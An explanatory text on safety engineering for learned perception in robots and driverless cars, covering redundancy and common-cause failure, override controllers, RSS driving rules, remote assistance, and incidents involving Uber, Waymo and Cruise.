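Engineers call each separate route from sensor to action a channel. Suppose a robot stops if either of two channels detects a person, and each channel misses one person in 1,000. If s is the share of misses that have a cause common to both channels, and the other misses are independent, then

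chance that both miss = s × 0.001 + ((1 − s) × 0.001)²

| Share of misses with a common cause | Two channels both miss | Three channels all miss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 billion |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 10,000 |
| All | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

If a tenth of the misses have a shared cause, the second channel cuts the miss rate about tenfold instead of a thousandfold. A third channel then adds almost nothing, because the shared causes make it miss too.

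Two networks can also fail together because some scenes are hard for both. Suppose 1% of the people a robot meets are wearing dark clothes in poor light, and each network misses one in ten of them but never misses anyone else. Each network then misses one person in 1,000 overall. Even if chance alone decides which of these people each network misses, both networks will miss one in 100 of them, or one in 10,000 people overall. That is a hundred times the one in a million we would get by multiplying the two networks' overall miss rates.

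Similar training data also makes networks more likely to fail together. The National Academies mention a system that relied on snow in the background to tell bears from dogs. A second network trained on the same photographs would probably learn the same shortcut. People who label training images sometimes forget to mark an object, and every network trained on those labels learns from the same mistake.

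Different kinds of sensor help more, because glare that blinds a camera doesn't affect radar. But if engineers train the camera and lidar networks on recordings from the same streets, and no kangaroos appear in those recordings, both networks will lack examples of them.

It is also hard to show that two channels are independent. About 3,000 trials without a miss are enough to show that one channel misses at most one person in a thousand, but showing that both miss the same person at most once in a million takes about 3 million. Engineers who instead multiply the two miss rates are assuming independence, and most of the reliability they claim depends on that assumption.

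Adding a second channel also increases false alarms. If either channel can stop the robot, and each raises a false alarm in 5% of runs, the robot may stop needlessly in almost 10% of runs.

### A simple controller that can overrule the network

Another approach is to let the network do the work but give a much simpler program the power to overrule it. Engineers can check the simple program by conventional means, which they can't do for the network. On a mobile robot in a warehouse, it could work like this:

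1. The network proposes a movement for the next tenth of a second.
2. The simple program calculates whether the robot could still stop in time after making that movement.
3. If it could, the robot carries out the proposal. If not, the simple program brakes.

A robot moving at 2 metres a second that can brake at 2 metres per second squared needs 1 metre to stop, and it covers another 0.2 metres while carrying out the proposal. The simple program therefore brakes unless at least 1.2 metres ahead are clear. If a person might be walking towards the robot at 1.6 metres a second, the program has to allow about 1.8 metres more.

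An override can make dangerous actions much rarer. If the network outputs a dangerous command once every 100 hours, and the override fails to stop one in 10,000 of those commands, the robot does something dangerous about once every million hours.

All this depends on an accurate measurement of the clear distance. A laser scanner can measure that without recognising what is in the way, so relying on it requires far fewer assumptions about perception than relying on a network to label a person correctly. But a scanner that sweeps a flat plane at ankle height won't detect someone leaning in from above. The calculation also assumes the brakes work as well as expected, which they may not on a wet floor.

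The override protects only against the dangers that engineers have written rules for. A rule about distance will stop a robot from running into someone, but not from handing them a cup of boiling water with a loose lid.

### Driving rules written as formulas

Keeping clear of obstacles is not enough for a car, which has to drive close to other moving vehicles. In 2017, Mobileye published a set of formal driving rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). They cover following distances, cutting in, right of way and driving where the view is blocked. The rule for following another car is

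safe distance = v × t + ½ × a × t² + (v + a × t)² / (2 × b) − f² / (2 × m)

Here v is the speed of the car behind and f the speed of the car in front. The car behind takes time t to respond, might accelerate at up to a during that time, and then brakes at b or harder. The car in front brakes no harder than m.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres a second, about 45 miles an hour. With a response time of half a second, and values of 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared for a, b and m, the safe distance is about 40 metres. As long as the assumptions hold, a car that keeps this distance can't run into the car in front, however suddenly that car brakes. This can be proved mathematically, without hundreds of millions of miles of driving.

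The safe distance depends on the values the designers choose. If they assume their own car can always brake at 6 metres per second squared instead of 4, it falls to 22 metres. That makes it much easier to drive in heavy traffic, but the proof no longer covers roads too slippery for such hard braking.

RSS assumes that the car's perception is correct. If the car in front is travelling at 18 metres a second and the software measures 20, the calculated safe distance is about 5 metres too short. If the network misses a parked lorry, the car never applies the formula to it. Formal rules can therefore prevent bad decisions when the information is accurate, but they don't correct the perception network's errors.

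### Limits on where, when and how fast a robot operates

Companies can also keep a robot out of situations it handles badly. The conditions in which a system may operate are called its operational design domain. For example, a robotaxi's domain might be mapped city streets with a speed limit of 45 miles an hour, in dry weather. Waymo used such limits in response to its flood and freeway recalls.

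Lower speed is a particularly effective limit because braking distance grows with the square of speed. A car that brakes hard needs about 23 metres to stop from 40 miles an hour but only about 6 from 20. Slowing down also gives the perception system more time. The National Academies give the example of a car that can't identify an object 100 metres ahead. The car should slow down and approach, which may be enough to identify the object. If the object is unfamiliar and looks able to move, the car should give it a very wide berth.

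A limit works only if the system can tell when it is about to exceed that limit. The system can enforce limits on place and time of day with a satellite position and a clock, so these limits depend little on perception. Limits on fog or standing water need cameras and other sensors, usually with a learned network to interpret their data, and the National Academies warn that this network will make errors too.

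Suppose a car fails once per million miles within its limits and once per 1,000 miles outside them, and that 1% of its route would be outside them. Without a detector, it fails about 11 times per million miles. With a detector that catches 95% of departures from those limits in time, it fails about 1.5 times per million miles, a sevenfold improvement. A third of the remaining failures come from departures that the detector misses.

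Limits can't exclude everything unfamiliar either. Even on a street well within a car's limits, someone may ride past on a type of vehicle that was not in the training data.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's automated test cars killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had a safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and take over if necessary. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the sequence of events:

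| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 seconds | The safety driver looked down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show |
| 5.6 seconds | The system detected the woman and classified her as a vehicle, and later as an unknown object and a bicyclist |
| 1.2 seconds | The system determined that a collision was imminent, but did not brake |
| About 1 second | The safety driver looked up |
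| 0.02 seconds | The safety driver began to steer |
| Impact | The car hit the woman at 39 miles an hour |

The car first detected the woman from roughly 100 metres away, while travelling at about 45 miles an hour. A car that brakes hard can stop from that speed in about 30 metres, so the detection came early enough for the car to stop.

According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, the system treated the woman as a new object each time it changed its classification of her. It lost the record of her earlier movement, so it couldn't work out that she was walking into the car's path. Even a rule to slow down for anything moving towards the lane, whatever its label, would have needed that record.

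Uber's engineers had also added a one-second delay before emergency braking, which they called "action suppression", so that the car would not brake violently at false alarms. The design ruled out emergency braking when a crash was unavoidable and braking could only make it less severe. If the system had applied the brakes 1.2 seconds before the crash, and they had taken 0.3 seconds to act and then slowed the car at 7 metres per second squared, it would have hit the woman at about 20 miles an hour instead of 39.

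The engineers had a real problem, because a test car that brakes hard for every false alarm may cause rear-end crashes, but their solution relied entirely on the safety driver. The car, a Volvo, had its own emergency braking, a simple override of the kind described above, but Uber had switched it off during automated driving. According to IEEE Spectrum, the reason was possible interference between the two sets of sensors. Uber had also reduced the crew from two people to one.

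The NTSB named the safety driver's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. It described long periods of distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. It also named Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor, criticised Arizona's oversight, and noted that the woman was crossing outside a crosswalk, possibly with impaired judgment.

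This makes a human supervisor a worse backup than the redundancy formula implies. A driver who has to step in every few minutes stays alert, but attention probably fades over weeks of watching a car drive perfectly, so the supervisor may become less reliable as the network improves. After the crash, Uber put a second person back in the car, monitored the drivers' attention in real time and kept Volvo's emergency braking available.

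### Asking a person for help

Driverless taxis have nobody at the wheel, so companies have moved the human backup to an office. A remote assistant doesn't watch the car continuously but answers when it asks for help. Koopman argues that driverless taxis are not viable for general use without such people, and that four conditions have to hold for the arrangement to be safe:

1. The car knows when to ask.
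2. The assistant understands the scene.
3. The assistant has enough time, and enough control over the car, to resolve the problem.
4. Something keeps the assistant's own mistakes from doing harm.

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes how the company's cars get help from a remote human assistant. The car mostly sends questions, such as which lane a strange arrangement of cones is meant to close. The assistant sees live video from the car's cameras, which can be rewound, and a 3D view of what the software has detected. In the hardest cases, the assistant can suggest a path. The car keeps driving itself throughout and can reject the advice.

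Recognising when to ask for help is probably the hardest condition to meet, since current failure detectors miss many failures and networks are often confident when they are wrong. A car that doesn't recognise a closed freeway lane won't ask about it. Outsiders can't tell how reliably Waymo's cars ask when they should. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 investigation of seven companies by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, found that none would disclose how often their vehicles get help. Waymo did tell the senator that its cars resolve the vast majority of their questions before an assistant answers.

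A remote assistant may need more than a live picture to understand a scene. In Koopman's example, a person lying on the ground may have tripped or been hit by the car. The assistant might have to review the recording to find out, which Koopman estimates could take tens of seconds or longer. A car travelling at 30 miles an hour covers about 130 metres in ten seconds, so remote assistance is useful mainly to a car that can safely wait.

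Waymo agrees that remote assistants are not meant to prevent imminent collisions. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives the typical one-way signal delay as 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. Markey's staff consider the longer delay a serious risk, and cite research that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A quarter of a second hardly matters when a stopped car needs advice about traffic cones, but it matters much more for Tesla, which told Markey that its staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles an hour.

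The companies say that the car can refuse bad advice. In one of Waymo's videos, a car delays taking a suggested path because it has detected a cyclist who is about to cross it. This helps, but only with dangers that the car can detect by itself. When the car in Austin asked whether a school bus had active signals and the assistant wrongly answered no, the car drove on. It had asked because its software could not determine this with confidence, so the software had no reliable way to correct the answer. Koopman makes the same point about a car that asks whether a traffic light is red.

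A company could ask two human assistants the most dangerous questions and let the car proceed only if both say it is safe. If each wrongly says it is safe one time in 100, and their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong one time in 10,000. However, two people looking at the same blurred picture may well make the same mistake, and the company would need more staff.

### The San Francisco power cut

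On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and they got through more than 7,000 that day. But they sometimes sent a request to an assistant to confirm that it was safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), so many requests came in at once that a backlog built up, and some of the waiting cars added to the congestion.

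The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, says more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes. This is probably the better description, since one car could stop several times. People had to move at least 63 cars by hand. Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the one at the substation.

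A power cut can quickly overwhelm such a system. Suppose 1,000 cars each ask for help once an hour, and each question takes an assistant 30 seconds. On average, about eight assistants are busy. Then a power cut turns off the traffic lights, and every car reaches an unlit signal and asks for help after every two minutes of driving. The company would need 200 assistants to answer them all without delay. With 70, each car would wait more than four and a half minutes at every junction, not counting delays caused by other cars stopped ahead of it.

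These figures are invented, except for the 70 assistants, which is roughly how many Waymo had on duty worldwide in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars. One assistant for every 43 cars may be plenty when the cars' problems are unrelated, but a power cut gives hundreds of cars the same problem at once.

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this was an "operational management failure" and did not look like a fault in the cars' software. That seems right about the driving, but the rule for when a car asks for confirmation was also part of the design. Waymo says it introduced the confirmation checks out of caution when its fleet was small, and that they had worked in smaller power cuts. Asking causes little delay when an assistant is free, but in a power cut each question makes every other car wait longer. A car that decides by itself whether to ask doesn't account for that delay. Stanford CIS,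 a centre for internet law and policy, similarly notes that clearing the cars that blocked one another may require moving some before others, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent.

Waymo can now tell the whole fleet about a power cut, so that cars can cross dark junctions without requesting human confirmation. This removes the bottleneck, but also a human check at junctions where other drivers may be confused. The change is specific to power cuts, and an earthquake could create situations that no one has prepared for. Koopman wants companies to plan for earthquakes and hurricanes before they experience one.

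### When the fallback does the harm

Most of these safeguards end in a fallback, which for a car usually means stopping or pulling over. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told Markey that a truck will pull safely off the freeway if no assistant answers. Stopping or pulling over is sensible, but not always the safest option.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked hard, hit her and stopped. It then moved to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour. She survived with serious injuries.

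Cruise explained the cause in its recall report to NHTSA the following month. The software had classified the crash as a side impact, after which the car was supposed to move out of traffic. The company recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that they would stay still in a similar crash. By then, California had suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars.

Pulling over is the right response to many minor collisions, and here the software did so as designed. But the manoeuvre relied on the perception system, which had already failed to detect that the woman was under the car. A human driver who had just hit someone would almost certainly have got out to look.

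A Waymo car that hit a pupil in Santa Monica at low speed responded differently, stopping in its lane almost immediately, according to the NTSB. An assistant called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. The pupil had minor injuries and had already walked to the side of the road. Waymo nevertheless told Markey that its cars are designed to pull over after detecting a collision, with or without human confirmation.

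A rule could require a car to stay still after any possible contact with a person until someone has checked around and underneath it. This would have prevented the second part of the Cruise accident, but it would also leave cars blocking the road after false alarms, and blocked roads made the power cut dangerous. Designers have to choose between these risks, and a good choice depends on how reliably the car can tell a collision with a person from a knock against a bin.

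### Safety cases

Since every safeguard depends on assumptions, engineers need a way to write them down and let others challenge them. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires one. According to the National Academies, each claim needs evidence and reasoning to support it, and the document has to keep up with changes to the system. Part of a safety case for a warehouse arm might look like this:

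| Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| A scanner detects anyone who comes within 1.5 metres | Trials with people of different heights, approaching from all sides | Nobody reaches in above the scanner's beam |
| The arm stops within half a second of the signal | Timed stops with the heaviest load | The brakes don't wear out between inspections |
| The network can't prevent the stop | Inspection of the separate wiring and software | Nobody changes either without a new review |

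None of these claims depends on the network's success rate. The argument for a driverless taxi is much harder to make because it has to rely on learned perception. It would also have to cover the remote assistants. A claim that they answer quickly enough would depend on an assumption about how many cars ask for help at once, and the power cut would have shown that assumption to be false.

Two international documents for road vehicles call for similar arguments about narrower problems. ISO 21448 covers harm that occurs even though nothing is broken, for instance because a neural network misreads a camera image. Developers have to look for situations that can lead to such harm, reduce the risk from known ones, and give evidence that the risk from unknown ones is acceptably low. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI components. Developers have to set safety requirements for the component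 and its training data, argue from evidence that the component meets them, and keep monitoring it after release.

None of the three prescribes a maximum failure rate, so the developer has to choose a target and justify it. This flexibility suits a new technology, but it also lets a company base a long, tidy argument on a weak assumption. The National Academies recommend that a separate team do the checking with its own test data.

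### What the National Academies concluded

The National Academies committee reviewed machine learning up to the end of 2024. It concluded that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards, because their training gives too little weight to rare events and can't guarantee consistent performance in all operating conditions. It said that learned components will never be perfect and that the rest of the system has to allow for this. It did not conclude that engineers should keep them out of safety-critical systems.

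The committee proposes changing how engineers specify and test a network. Engineers would divide the system's operating conditions into scenarios and set a separate accuracy target for each, with the strictest targets where errors do the most harm. Good results on empty roads could then no longer offset poor results with pedestrians at night. Each learned component would have a calibrated measure of uncertainty and its own detector for unfamiliar inputs. When a detector found something new, the company would collect examples, retrain the network and test it again.

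Engineers can test a novelty detector by leaving some kinds of object out of its training data and checking whether it flags them. The committee acknowledges that the result applies to real use only if those objects are typical of the surprises to come, which nobody can check before the system is in service. It therefore also wants independent investigations of accidents and near misses, and upgrades to systems already in use to remove the causes identified.
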